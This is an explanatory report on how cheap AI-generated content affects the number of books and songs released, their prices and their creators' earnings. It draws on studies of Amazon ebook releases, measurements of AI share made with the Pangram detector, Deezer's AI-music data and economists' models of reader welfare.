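# How cheap AI-generated content affects the volume, price and earnings of human creative work

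## How books, images and music are produced, sold and paid for

Generative AI is software, trained on existing works, that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, such software has cut the cost of making a book, picture or song to almost nothing. Self-publishing platforms, the largest of which is Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), let anyone sell books without a publisher. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that new ebook releases on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025.

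People disagree about how cheap AI-generated content affects human creative work. Some think abundance devalues it, while others think it shifts value towards quality and whoever can pick out good work. The fullest evidence comes from self-published ebooks, partly because Amazon has over two thirds of the world's ebook market. Stock images, fan art, commissioned illustration, freelance work and music serve as comparisons.

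### First copies and further copies

Most of the cost of a novel is in the first copy, which takes the same months to write whether the book sells ten copies or a million. Further copies are cheap, and digital ones are nearly free. On KDP, printing a 250-page paperback costs the author $4.00 in the example on Amazon's *Earn more with us* page, while delivering an ebook costs six cents on average, according to Amazon's *eBook Royalties*.

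People decide whether to make a work by comparing what they expect it to earn with what the first copy costs. If writing a guidebook takes $2,000 worth of someone's time, only guidebooks expected to earn more than that are worth writing. If the cost drops to $200, guidebooks expected to earn between $200 and $2,000 become worth writing too, and people who had stayed out of the market come in. Economists call this entry, and it is why a fall in first-copy costs raises the number of sellers even when readers have no more money to spend.

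Creators of ebooks, recordings and stock photographs make one original and sell or license it repeatedly, or take a share of a subscription service's revenue. In commissioned illustration and much freelance writing, the client pays for the original to be made. With AI, a novelist competes with more novels, while a commissioned illustrator may also lose work to clients who make the pictures themselves.

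### The fall in costs before AI

Generative AI has brought the second big fall within twenty years in the cost of bringing creative work to market. *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* (Waldfogel, 2017) describes the first. By one industry estimate, a record label used to spend about $1 million to launch an album by a new artist, which covered recording, a video, airplay and shipping. By the 2010s, a musician could put a song on iTunes for about $10, though this paid only for the listing. As late as 2006, a writer who wanted commercial success needed an agent to persuade an editor at a major publishing house, and agents rejected most manuscripts.

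Amazon's Kindle e-reader arrived at the end of 2007, and by the end of 2013 ebooks made up about a quarter of trade book sales, as Gilbert recounts in *E-Books*. Authors could upload a manuscript to Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) and sell it in several countries without anyone's permission. Waldfogel puts the number of new self-published titles at about 85,000 in 2008 and almost 400,000 in 2012.

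Self-publishing brought the flood of amateur work that many critics expected, but it also brought good books. Waldfogel and Reimers (2015), in *Storming the gatekeepers*, found that books that were originally self-published made up a tenth of bestseller listings by 2013, and almost a third in romantic fiction. Book prices had fallen by 10 to 15 percent in four years, which they estimated was worth $2–3 billion a year to readers.

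Why would lowering the bar let in good books? If publishers could tell in advance how well each manuscript would sell, it wouldn't. They would already have taken all the best ones, and every newcomer would be worse than the worst book on their lists. But they can't tell. In the screenwriter William Goldman's phrase about Hollywood, "nobody knows anything", and only some 5 to 10 percent of new creative products earn back their costs. Waldfogel sets this out with a simple model. A gatekeeper's guess at a work's revenue is the true figure plus an error:

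y′ = y + ε

A work goes ahead if its guessed revenue, y′, is above the cost threshold T. When digitisation lowers the threshold to T′, works with guesses between T′ and T also go ahead. If the error in the guess, ε, is always zero, their true revenues lie in that same modest range. If ε is large, their true revenues can lie anywhere, and some manuscripts that every publisher turned down become bestsellers.

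Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated how much listeners gained from the growth in recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008. It is hard to know which third of these products would have existed anyway, so they made the calculation under two assumptions. The first is that investors predict sales perfectly, so the third that would have existed is the third that sold best, and the rest adds little. The second is that investors rely on an imperfect forecast, based on what they could have known at the time, so the third they choose misses many hits. The estimated gain from the extra music was nearly twenty times larger under the second assumption than under the first.

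That multiple depends heavily on how unpredictable success is, and it varies by medium. Waldfogel (2022) estimated it at about 13 for television, 9 for books and 4 for films in a later chapter, *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*. The figure for books is rough because it is based on bestseller lists alone and on a guess that 1,500 of the year's bestsellers would have existed without digitisation.

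Authors who stayed with traditional publishers also seem to have gained, since they could now threaten to leave. In *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*, Peukert and Reimers (2018) studied more than 90,000 book deals and found that authors got better terms once self-publishing became a serious alternative. Hviid, Jacques and Izquierdo Sanches were less positive, arguing that ebooks had ended the shortage of books but made it hard for buyers to tell which ones were good.

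### How an ebook reaches Amazon

The procedure has changed little since then. The author uploads a text and a cover, fills in a description, picks a price and a royalty option, and waits for Amazon to approve the book. KDP charges nothing to list a book, even one that never sells, and no editor decides whether it is worth publishing. Amazon does screen for illegal, infringing, offensive or misleading content, using both software and human reviewers. Since September 2026 it has also capped uploads at two titles per format a week, as Holloway (2026) reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*.

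Amazon then pays the author a percentage of the list price on each sale. There are two rates:

| Option | List price on Amazon.com | Author receives |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | $2.99 to $12.99 | 70 percent of list price, less delivery costs |
| 35 percent | $0.99 to $200 | 35 percent of list price |

Amazon limited its 70 percent royalty to ebooks with a list price of $9.99 or less from 2007 until 7 July 2026, when its *eBook List Price Requirements* raised the limit to $12.99. Authors earn 35 percent on sales to customers outside certain territories, whichever royalty option they chose.

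Under these rules, authors keep a much larger share of some prices than of others. A 99-cent ebook earns its author 35 cents. A $2.99 ebook earns $1.79 in Amazon's example, which assumes a fairly large file, and closer to $2 with average delivery costs. An author who drops the price from $2.99 to 99 cents therefore needs five or six times as many sales to earn the same money. A $12.99 ebook earns about $9, but a $13.99 ebook earns about $4.90 because it gets the lower royalty rate. To earn $9 at that rate, the author would have to charge $26. Authors can also enrol an ebook in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, which pays them from a monthly pool based on the number of pages read.

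### AI-generated and AI-assisted books

Amazon has required authors to disclose AI-generated content to the company since September 2023, when Publishers Weekly covered the new rule in *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform*. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* classify content by whether a person or an AI tool created the content itself.

Authors must disclose AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content. Content is AI-generated if an AI tool created the text, images or translation, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". It is AI-assisted if the author created it and used AI tools to brainstorm, edit, refine or check it.

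Amazon classes a book as AI-generated if a machine wrote the draft, even if the novelist rewrote every sentence, and as AI-assisted if the novelist wrote the manuscript and then ran it through an AI editor. A reader might struggle to tell the two apart. A novel written entirely by a human also needs a disclosure if AI made its cover. The US Copyright Office applies a different test, protecting AI output only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements. Heavy rewriting can therefore help an author win copyright, but it does not change Amazon's classification of the book as AI-generated.

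Authors disclose AI use to Amazon, but Amazon doesn't pass this on to shoppers. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, quotes a reviewer who complained about a company that would "sell AI slop without at least informing its customers". Researchers can't see the disclosures either, so to find out which books contain AI text, they have to run samples through an AI detector, a classifier that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage.

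### What generative AI changes

The Kindle changed who could sell a book but did very little to help anyone write one. Generative AI makes the writing itself much cheaper. Krass mentions Coral Hart, who used chatbots to write and publish 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year. The novels reportedly sold about 50,000 copies in total, or about 250 each. That would be a poor return for a conventional novelist who spent a year on a book, but it may be a good one for a book that took less than two days on average.

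The lesson of the Kindle years is harder to apply to AI. It depended on new books coming from roughly the same pool as the old ones, by writers whom publishers had misjudged. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that AI may change the pool. It can let someone who couldn't have written a book produce a passable one, and it can either help a skilled writer or replace the skill. They ask what happens to quality when the number of books and the average both change, using "quality" narrowly to mean whatever makes people buy a book.

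If the number of books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the spread of quality stays the same, readers gain because the 100th-best book is better and the average book is as good as before. If the number rises but average quality falls, whether readers gain depends on which part of the ranking is compared. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with 200,000 books before AI and a million after it, with the same bell-shaped spread of quality but an average half a standard deviation lower. On those figures, the number of fairly good books, more than two standard deviations above the old average, would rise from about 4,550 to 6,200, while the number of outstanding ones, more than three above it, would fall from about 270 to 230.

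The illustration assumes that AI shifts the whole pool of books. If human authors instead keep writing as before and AI books are added to theirs, none of the best books are lost, and a bad AI book can at worst make better ones harder to find.

### Four quantities that can move apart

Arguments about AI and creative work often go wrong because people on each side are measuring different things. At least four quantities are in play:

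- the number of works on sale
- the price of each work
- the earnings of each creator
- the total value to buyers, or consumer surplus, which is what the works are worth to the people who buy them, minus what they pay

It is tempting to assume that these move together, so that a flood of books means cheap books, poor authors and either happy or miserable readers, depending on one's politics. They needn't. Imagine a tiny market with ten authors. Each has one book at $5 and sells 100 copies, and each copy is worth $8 to its reader. For simplicity, authors keep the whole price. Now ten newcomers arrive with two AI-written books each. Here are three ways it could go:

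| | Books | Price | Average earnings per author | Earnings per original author | Value to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | $5 | $500 | $500 | $3,000 |
| A. New books sell, prices fall | 30 | $4 | $280 | $400 | $4,800 |
| B. New books sell nothing | 30 | $5 | $250 | $500 | $3,000 |
| C. Readers buy new books by mistake | 30 | $5 | $250 | $400 | $1,800 |

In case A, competition pushes every price down to $4. The original books sell as many copies as before, and the new ones sell a total of 400 copies to readers who value them at $6 each. In case C, prices stay the same, but 200 of the 1,000 sales are of AI books that turn out to be worth only $2 to the people who paid $5 for them.

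The number of books triples in every case, so it can't be used alone to tell who is better off. Case B has the lowest average earnings in the table, tied with C, but no author in it has lost money. The average fell only because it now includes ten people with no sales. The original authors lose the same amount in A and C, although readers are much better off in A and much worse off in C. One therefore can't infer from authors' losses whether readers are worse off, or from readers' gains that authors are unharmed.

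Something similar happened when costs first fell. US tax records show about half a million self-employed people in the creative industries in 1997 and about a million in 2016. Waldfogel found in the 2022 chapter that their total earnings rose from roughly $16 billion to $24 billion, while their average earnings fell about 20 percent, from $30,000 to about $24,000. In census survey data, earnings held steady at the middle and top of the creative occupations and fell at the bottom. The average probably fell because more part-timers and beginners entered, rather than because established artists earned less, though Waldfogel calls the evidence only suggestive.

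## How many more works there are, and how many are made with AI

### Counting new ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new ebooks by searching Amazon. For every month from January 2020 to December 2025, they searched for English-language ebooks in each of Amazon's 30 book categories and noted the total at the top of the results. Amazon gives totals below 1,000 exactly and rounds larger ones, to the nearest 10,000 for the biggest categories. For mid-sized categories, they got a closer figure by counting the pages of results, which hold 16 books each. Seven categories, including romance and self-help, grew so big that Amazon gave only the roughest totals, so Reimers and Waldfogel added up the totals for 148 subcategories instead.

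Amazon listed about 100,000 new ebooks a month until mid-2022 and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. Over the six years it listed more than ten million. Annual listings rose less sharply than the monthly figures, from 1.29 million in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025, or about 2.4 times as many. They grew by about a third in 2023 and only slightly in 2024, so more than two thirds of the rise from 2022 to 2025 came in the last year.

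This is a count of listings, so the same text sold under two titles counts twice. It also includes only books still on sale on Amazon at the time of the search, which may make the early years look a little smaller than they were. Reimers and Waldfogel left May 2024 out of the monthly series because Amazon's search returned oddly large numbers for it. But these problems seem too small to make a flat market look like one that tripled.

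Growth was uneven across categories. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books grew 9.1 times, sports and outdoors 6.9 times, self-help 5.3 times and computing 4.5 times. Romance and mystery roughly tripled. Literature and fiction grew only 1.3 times, and education and teaching shrank slightly. One plausible reason for the difference is that a passable travel guide needs mostly facts that a chatbot already has, and tourists don't much mind who wrote it.

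### Checking the AI share in two ways

The rise started soon after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that AI caused it but doesn't prove it. Reimers and Waldfogel took a random sample of 48,193 of these books, downloaded a 1,000-word preview of each and ran it through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They counted a book as made with AI if Pangram flagged any of the preview as AI text. The share of such books was close to zero until the end of 2022. It reached 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and over 60 percent during 2025.

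They then estimated the same share without using a detector at all. Suppose that people would have kept publishing human-written books at the 2022 rate, and that every book above that rate is an AI book. Then:

implied AI share = (releases now − average releases in 2022) / releases now

The 2022 average was about 107,000 books a month. In a month with 300,000 releases, 193,000 are above it, so the implied AI share is 193,000 / 300,000, or 64 percent. This is close to what Pangram found. The formula also works on yearly totals, though the detected shares are lower here because they are averages for the year rather than the highest level reached:

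| Year | New ebooks | Implied AI share | Detected AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,758,187 | 27% | 23% |
| 2024 | 1,841,872 | 30% | 34% |
| 2025 | 3,075,328 | 58% | 53% |

The two methods could easily have disagreed, so their agreement is good evidence that AI accounts for most of the growth. It also suggests that the number of human-written books has changed little. If the detected shares are accurate, there were about 1.35 million human-written books in 2023, 1.22 million in 2024 and 1.45 million in 2025, compared with 1.29 million in 2022.

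The agreement isn't proof, because both shares could be wrong by the same amount. If Pangram missed 200,000 AI books in a year when people wrote 200,000 fewer books themselves, the two shares would still match. The agreement also doesn't prove that each AI book is an extra one, since some authors may have switched to AI while new human authors took their place.

The match between AI share and growth in releases is looser within categories. Business and money has the third-highest AI share of the 30 categories for 2023–25, but its releases grew only 1.6-fold, which suggests that AI wrote many books there that people would otherwise have written themselves. Romance releases tripled, though the category has one of the lowest AI shares. Comics and children's books have the lowest shares, but this may not show that they use little AI, since a text detector can't identify AI-generated pictures.

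### How AI detectors work and how they err

These findings all depend on the AI detector, Pangram. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the other large study of the book market, also used Pangram's AI scores. It covers 14,419 self-published genre novels.

Pangram is a neural network trained on examples of human and machine writing to tell them apart. Unlike GPTZero, it doesn't rely on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that has tested three detectors. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it on those to reduce such errors.

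When the two studies came out, the current version of the detector gave each passage a score from 0 to 1. It treated scores up to 0.25 as human and scores of 0.75 or more as AI, with two grades of AI assistance in between. These categories don't match Amazon's, so Pangram may flag a chapter that Amazon would count as AI-assisted. Pangram also warns that when human and AI writing are mixed, the detector can't tell which words or sentences are AI-written.

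Detectors make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is human text flagged as AI, and a false negative is AI text passed as human. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite rates of 0.04 percent and 0.14 percent for version 3.3, the one they used. The rates vary with the type of writing, as Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) show in *Pangram 3.3*, the company's own account of its tests:

| Human text wrongly flagged | | AI text missed | |
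|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form creative writing | 0.01% | Creative writing | 0.23% |
| How-to articles | 0.04% | Academic writing | 0.00% |
| Poetry | 0.49% | Sample of chatbot conversations | 1.50% |

These are the company's own figures, on texts it chose. Reimers and Waldfogel picked Pangram because it clearly outperformed the others in an independent comparison of detectors, but real books can be harder to classify than test sets. Some people disguise AI text with programs called "humanizers". New chatbots also write in ways that an older detector wasn't trained on. When it released version 3.3 in May 2026, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that the previous version had classified some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and had sometimes mislabelled the later parts of long AI documents.

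Pangram 4, which the company released in July 2026, wrongly flags about one document in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. On the dataset used to compare the two generations, Pangram 3 missed 1.99 percent of AI texts and Pangram 4 missed 0.34 percent, according to Kharisma (2026) in *Pangram 4 review*, a post on a software company's blog. Pangram 3's miss rate there is about fourteen times the 0.14 percent that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite for version 3.3. Differences between versions may explain part of the gap, but a miss rate clearly depends a lot on which texts the testers use.

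Most of these known weaknesses lead to missed AI text, so the counts of AI books are more likely to be too low than too high. False positives are a smaller worry. The best evidence is that Pangram flagged almost none of the 9,923 books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample from 2020 to 2022, when very few people could have used AI to write one. These books came from all 30 categories, including ones full of lists and instructions, which Masrour and colleagues say are more prone to false positives.

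### How a tiny error can misplace a whole book

Even a very low rate of false positives can matter if the detector checks a book many times. Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained the full text of every novel, and Pangram divided each chapter into short passages, or windows, and labelled them one by one. A book's score is the percentage of windows with any label other than "Human Written". Chakrabarty and colleagues then sorted the books into three groups:

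- no AI text, if Pangram flagged no windows at all (62.9 percent of books)
- light AI text, if it flagged up to 25 percent of them (17.1 percent)
- substantial AI text, if it flagged more than 25 percent (20 percent)

A single false positive is therefore enough to move a human-written novel out of the "no AI text" group. If the chance of a false positive in any one window is p, and the book has W windows, the chance of at least one is

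1 − (1 − p)^W

A human-written novel of 80,000 words, split into windows of 400 words, has 200 windows. If the chance of a false positive in each window is 0.04 percent, the overall rate for Pangram version 3.3, the chance that Pangram flags at least one window is 7.7 percent. If the chance per window is 0.01 percent, the rate for long-form creative writing, it is about 2 percent.

At the higher rate, roughly 5 of the 17.1 percentage points in the "light AI text" group would be novels with no AI text. At the lower rate, a little over 1 point would be. The true number could be above this range because Pangram measured its error rates on whole test texts, not on windows cut from novels, and shorter passages are usually harder to judge. It could also be below the range because false positives probably cluster in books by authors with an unusual style, so they would affect fewer books than if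 they were spread evenly.

The "substantial AI text" group is much less likely to include human-written books by mistake. A human-written novel of 200 windows would need more than 50 false positives to be placed in it, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. It would happen only if the detector consistently misclassified a particular author's writing.

### Why one study finds 60 percent and the other 20

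The headline figures for AI books on Amazon, "over 60 percent" and "20 percent", differ mostly because the teams counted different things.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Effect on Chakrabarty and colleagues' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 | Lower |
| What counts as an AI book | Any AI text | More than 25% AI text | Lower |
| Text tested | 1,000-word preview | Whole book | Higher |
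| Type of book | All 30 categories | Self-published genre fiction | Lower |
| Sales | All listings | Only titles with some sales activity | Lower |

The estimates depend heavily on the period and definition used. Reimers and Waldfogel's yearly figures work out to about 40 percent for 2023–25 as a whole. If Chakrabarty and colleagues had counted every book with any flagged text, as Reimers and Waldfogel did, their share would have been 37.1 percent instead of 20. On roughly the same terms, the two estimates are about 40 and 37 percent, rather than 60 and 20.

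The remaining figures are this close partly by luck, because the other differences have opposite effects. A full text gives the detector many more chances to find AI writing. If one passage in ten of a novel is AI text, scattered at random, a preview of three passages has only about a 27 percent chance of including any. This is probably why Reimers and Waldfogel found so few mixed books. Pangram judged only about 5 percent of their previews to be a mix of human and AI text.

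Romance, literature and fiction, mystery, and science fiction and fantasy are among the eight categories with the lowest AI shares in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample. A study of novels would therefore tend to find a lower AI share than a study of all books, because it leaves out the travel guides and computing manuals where AI is most common.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also dropped any title that never ranked better than 1.5 millionth in Amazon sales, to exclude listings with essentially no sales. Since AI books sell less on average, this probably removed more of them than of human-written books. The effect could be large, because over a third of the 2023–25 books that Reimers and Waldfogel ran through the detector had no sales rank at all on the day they checked.

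The 25 percent cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but moving it doesn't change the result much. The share of novels with substantial AI text is 24.9 percent with a 10 percent cutoff and 15 percent with a 50 percent cutoff.

Reimers and Waldfogel's average for 2025, 53 percent, is the figure to use for how much of what arrives on Amazon contains AI text. For how many of the novels readers buy are largely AI-written, 20 percent is closer, though it is an average over three years in which the share rose in every genre.

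Companies that sell AI detectors sometimes publish much higher figures. Originality.ai, for example, has counted AI books in single categories. Such counts may be accurate for the category, but they are weak evidence about books in general, because AI shares differ so much between categories and a company selling a detector has good reason to choose categories where the share is likely to be high.

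### Why official registers missed the rise

US copyright registrations show no boom before 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the US Copyright Office registered about 152,000 non-dramatic literary works in 2020 and 156,000 in 2024, with ups and downs in between. This isn't surprising, because self-published authors often don't register their books, and AI-written books may not qualify for protection.

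Publishers identify books by ISBN, a standard number that the company Bowker issues in the United States. Here the figures fell just as AI books were spreading. Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026) gives Bowker's totals:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published | 2,459,367 | 2,637,565 | 2,545,885 | 3,529,980 |
| Traditionally published | 584,283 | 563,019 | 602,428 | 642,242 |

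The number of self-published titles fell 3.5 percent in 2024 and then rose 38.7 percent in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel cite different Bowker totals, which also fell, from 2.74 million books in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024.

ISBNs are a poor measure of the number of new books because they miss some and count others several times. Jane Friedman's *Book output tops 4 million in 2025 in the US* points out that many ebooks have no ISBN. A chatbot-written guide that exists only on Kindle may therefore never appear in Bowker's figures. But a book that comes out in hardback, paperback and ebook needs three ISBNs, so if more authors publish in several formats, the number of ISBNs rises even if the number of new books doesn't.

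Even so, the 2025 jump in ISBNs fits the two-thirds rise in new ebooks on Amazon that year. Bowker's Andrew Kovacs attributed the jump partly to new tools that help authors write, publish and market their books, and partly to the ease of publishing in several formats. Self-help and the five most popular self-published genres, which include travel, accounted for over half of the total increase. Travel and self-help are also two of the three fastest-growing categories on Amazon. The ISBN figures don't show how many of the new books contain AI text, but they make it less likely that the rise on Amazon is just a quirk of its search page.

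### AI music and how many people listen to it

AI uploads have grown even faster in music. Deezer, a French streaming service, has run its own AI detector since January 2025, when about 10 percent of the tracks it received each day were AI-generated. The share was 18 percent by April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). A year later it was 44 percent, or almost 75,000 tracks a day, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

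AI tracks first passed half of uploads to Deezer in June 2026, but only at the peak. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an October announcement from Deezer, reports the newest figures, which are nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day and more than 50 percent of uploads "on peak days". So AI tracks may still be a little under half of uploads on an ordinary day.

Deezer's totals for AI tracks are higher than its daily figures imply. It detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and over 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves more than 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 120,000 a day. Deezer says it received 75,000 to 90,000 a day. Perhaps it also found AI tracks among older uploads as its detector improved.

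The detector looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that music generators leave in the sound. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) says the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Unlike the book studies, Deezer counts only fully AI-generated work, so its share would be higher if it included songs people made with some help from AI. A study covered in Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) found that almost 40 percent of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI, though it seems to define AI use more broadly than Deezer does.

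AI-generated tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer. Up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 percent across the whole catalogue. If the 2025 fraud rate for AI-generated tracks still holds, genuine listening to them could be well under 1 percent of all streams on the platform.

Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which must partly explain their small share of listening there. But their share is also tiny on other services. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that fully AI-generated tracks make up about a third of monthly uploads to Apple Music but less than 0.5 percent of listening. *Qobuz has started tagging AI music* (Hazell, 2026) reports that AI-generated tracks get 0.38 percent of streams on Qobuz, a smaller service.

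Many people have an AI track or two in their collections, often without knowing it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. Because a single track is enough to be counted, even a low rate of false detections can inflate the 57 percent figure. If Deezer wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human tracks, nearly a tenth of people with 1,000 human-made songs would appear to have an AI track. Deezer states that its error rate is lower than that, and it applies its AI label to whole albums to reduce mistakes.

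AI books have had far more customers than AI music. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, novels with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of titles and 12 percent of sales.

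## Whether readers gain from the extra books

Readers buy some of these AI books, but they gain only if a book suits them better, or costs less, than what they would have read otherwise. Reimers and Waldfogel tried to estimate this gain by comparing how much people used new ebooks released from 2020 to 2025.

### What economists mean by quality

Reimers and Waldfogel treat whatever makes people buy a book as quality. That includes good prose if it attracts readers, but also an eye-catching cover, a famous author and a low price.

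This definition suits the question of what readers gain, because it relies on their own choices rather than on someone else's taste. But it leaves out a lot, including how much readers value a book once they have read it. A book of poems that 200 people treasure ranks below a thriller that 2,000 people forget within a week. A misleading description raises a book's measured quality, because people pay before they find out. Reimers and Waldfogel accept that commercial success and cultural importance differ. Their latest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), is titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. "Usage" replaces "quality" in the title and is a better name for what they measured.

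The researchers had no sales figures for these books, so they counted the ratings each one had received by April 2026. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they counted twice, two months apart, worked out how fast ratings grow at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after release. Just over half the books in their sample had no ratings. They gave each of those a small number instead of zero, based on how often unrated books of the same age picked up ratings between the two counts.

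### Why a worse average can still mean a better choice

Average quality includes all the books that nobody reads. Readers mostly choose from near the top, so they care how good the 100th-best or 1,000th-best book is, and much less about lower-ranked books. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the Justified Posteriors podcast about the paper, two economists discuss AI books as "shots on goal". Most of the books fail, but they are so cheap to produce that people can try a great many.

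Whether enough of them go in depends on how many there are and how much worse they are on average. Take Reimers and Waldfogel's illustration again, with 200,000 books before AI, a million after it, and an average half a standard deviation lower. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the quality of the kth-best of n books is about

μ + z(k/n)

Here μ is the average quality, and z(k/n) is how many standard deviations above average a book must be for only a fraction k/n of books to beat it. The 200th-best of 200,000 books is in the top 0.1 percent, which starts 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The 200th-best of a million is in the top 0.02 percent, which starts 3.54 standard deviations above the average. But the average is now −0.5, so the quality of the 200th-best book is 3.04.

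| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 1.64 | 1.14 |
| 200th-best book | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| 10,000th-best book | 1.64 | 1.83 |

The book at the 95th percentile is worse after AI because it is now the 50,000th-best book instead of the 10,000th-best. Readers choosing from the best 10,000 have better options, even though the book at any given percentile is worse.

In the note to their figure, Reimers and Waldfogel state that the 200th-best book improves, but on the numbers they give, it gets slightly worse. The book at a given rank is better than before only below about the 736th place. This is because a bell curve thins out faster further from the middle, so having five times as many books makes up for the lower average quality among fairly good books but not among outstanding ones.

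The slip is only in the illustration. Their findings come from 331,360 real ebooks, and they tested for this pattern in three ways that don't need an AI detector: they compared earlier months with later ones, compared fast-growing categories with slower ones, and measured how ratings changed as the number of releases in a category rose. All three tests gave much the same answer. In the third, a doubling of releases went with about 35 percent fewer ratings for a typical book.

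At a given rank, though, books mostly received more ratings. Books ranked below about 600th among the month's releases in their category got more than twice as many ratings when releases doubled. For the top 200, there was no detectable difference. The top 200 in each of the 30 categories add up to 6,000 new books a month, which is more than enough for most people. A thriller fan who sticks to the most popular new releases has probably gained nothing from AI, but someone who wants a walking guide to an obscure valley may well have.

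A small difference could have gone undetected. The sample had about 160 books per category per month, and an average category had about 3,300 releases before AI, so only about ten of the sampled books would have been in the top 200. But the result is what one would expect if people kept writing their usual books and AI added others that rarely reached the top.

### How far behind AI books are

Reimers and Waldfogel then used the detector to compare AI books directly with human-written ones from 2023 to 2025. Within the same category and month, AI books had 61 percent fewer ratings. Their star ratings were also about 0.2 lower on Amazon's five-star scale.

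Readers of AI books may simply not rate them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that when a book has few ratings, people may not be reading it, or not liking it, or both. Sales ranks offer a check because they don't depend on ratings. Among books with a sales rank, Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books' rank numbers were about 35 percent higher, meaning worse, than those of other books. When they included books with no rank and assumed that these sold worse than all the others, AI books' rank numbers were about 2.2 times as high. Chakrabarty and colleagues had sales estimates from a panel covering about 95 percent of the ebooks sold on Amazon each day. Their figures imply that novels with substantial AI text sold about 45 percent fewer copies per title than other novels.

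Most of the fall in the average number of ratings per book must come from the growing share of AI books, because ratings per human-written book held roughly steady throughout. If the same number of readers had spread themselves over three times as many books, human-written books would have received fewer ratings too, however good they were.

No AI books were among the most-used new releases in 2023, but some were by 2025. Over the same period, AI books in general moved closer to human-written ones in both ratings and stars.

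### Bad tools or inexperienced authors

AI books could be less popular because AI makes books worse, or because the people who use it would not have written popular books anyway. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight small categories, including romantasy, world history and US travel. Over 40 percent of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by authors who were already publishing. Among the earlier authors, the more successful ones used AI less.

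They then compared books by the same author, some with AI text and some without:

| | AI books against all human-written books | AI books against the same author's other books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% fewer ratings | 35% fewer ratings |
| 2024 | 84% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 2025 | 78% fewer | 29% fewer |

The overall gaps are wider than the 61 percent above because this is a different sample and the comparison doesn't adjust for category or month. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that 35 to 40 percent of the gap remains when the author is the same, since 35 is about 40 percent of 89. On the logarithmic scale of their regressions, where the parts due to the author and to AI add up to the whole gap, only about a fifth remains. By either measure, most of the gap comes from which authors use AI.

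Even the remaining part may not be entirely due to AI, because authors decide which books to use it for and may choose the ones they care about least. The sample also left out anyone with more than ten books, including people who publish AI books by the dozen.

Reimers and Waldfogel think the gap for the same author is shrinking because AI is getting better. This is plausible, but their data are weak evidence for it, because the change from 35 to 29 percent is much smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The overall gap closed mainly because better authors started using AI. If that continues, average ratings for AI books could keep rising even if the software doesn't improve.

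### What the extra books are worth

To put a value on all this, Reimers and Waldfogel used a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose between products. Each person picks whichever option gives them the most utility, including the option of not buying. Person i's utility from book j is

u_ij = δ_j + ζ_i + (1 − σ)ε_ij

The first term, δ_j, is the book's average appeal, or quality. The second, ζ_i, is how much the person likes new ebooks in general, and ε_ij is their personal taste for this particular book. The model is "nested" because all the books form one group, separate from the option of buying nothing.

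σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one book replaces another. If it is close to 1, books are nearly interchangeable, so a new book mostly takes readers from the others. If it is 0, books are no closer substitutes for each other than for buying nothing, so a new book adds more purchases. Reimers and Waldfogel used 0.443, from their earlier research on the book market.

Nobody can observe δ_j directly, but the model allows one to work it out from each book's market share:

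δ_j = ln(s_j) − ln(s_0) − σ ln(s_j / (1 − s_0))

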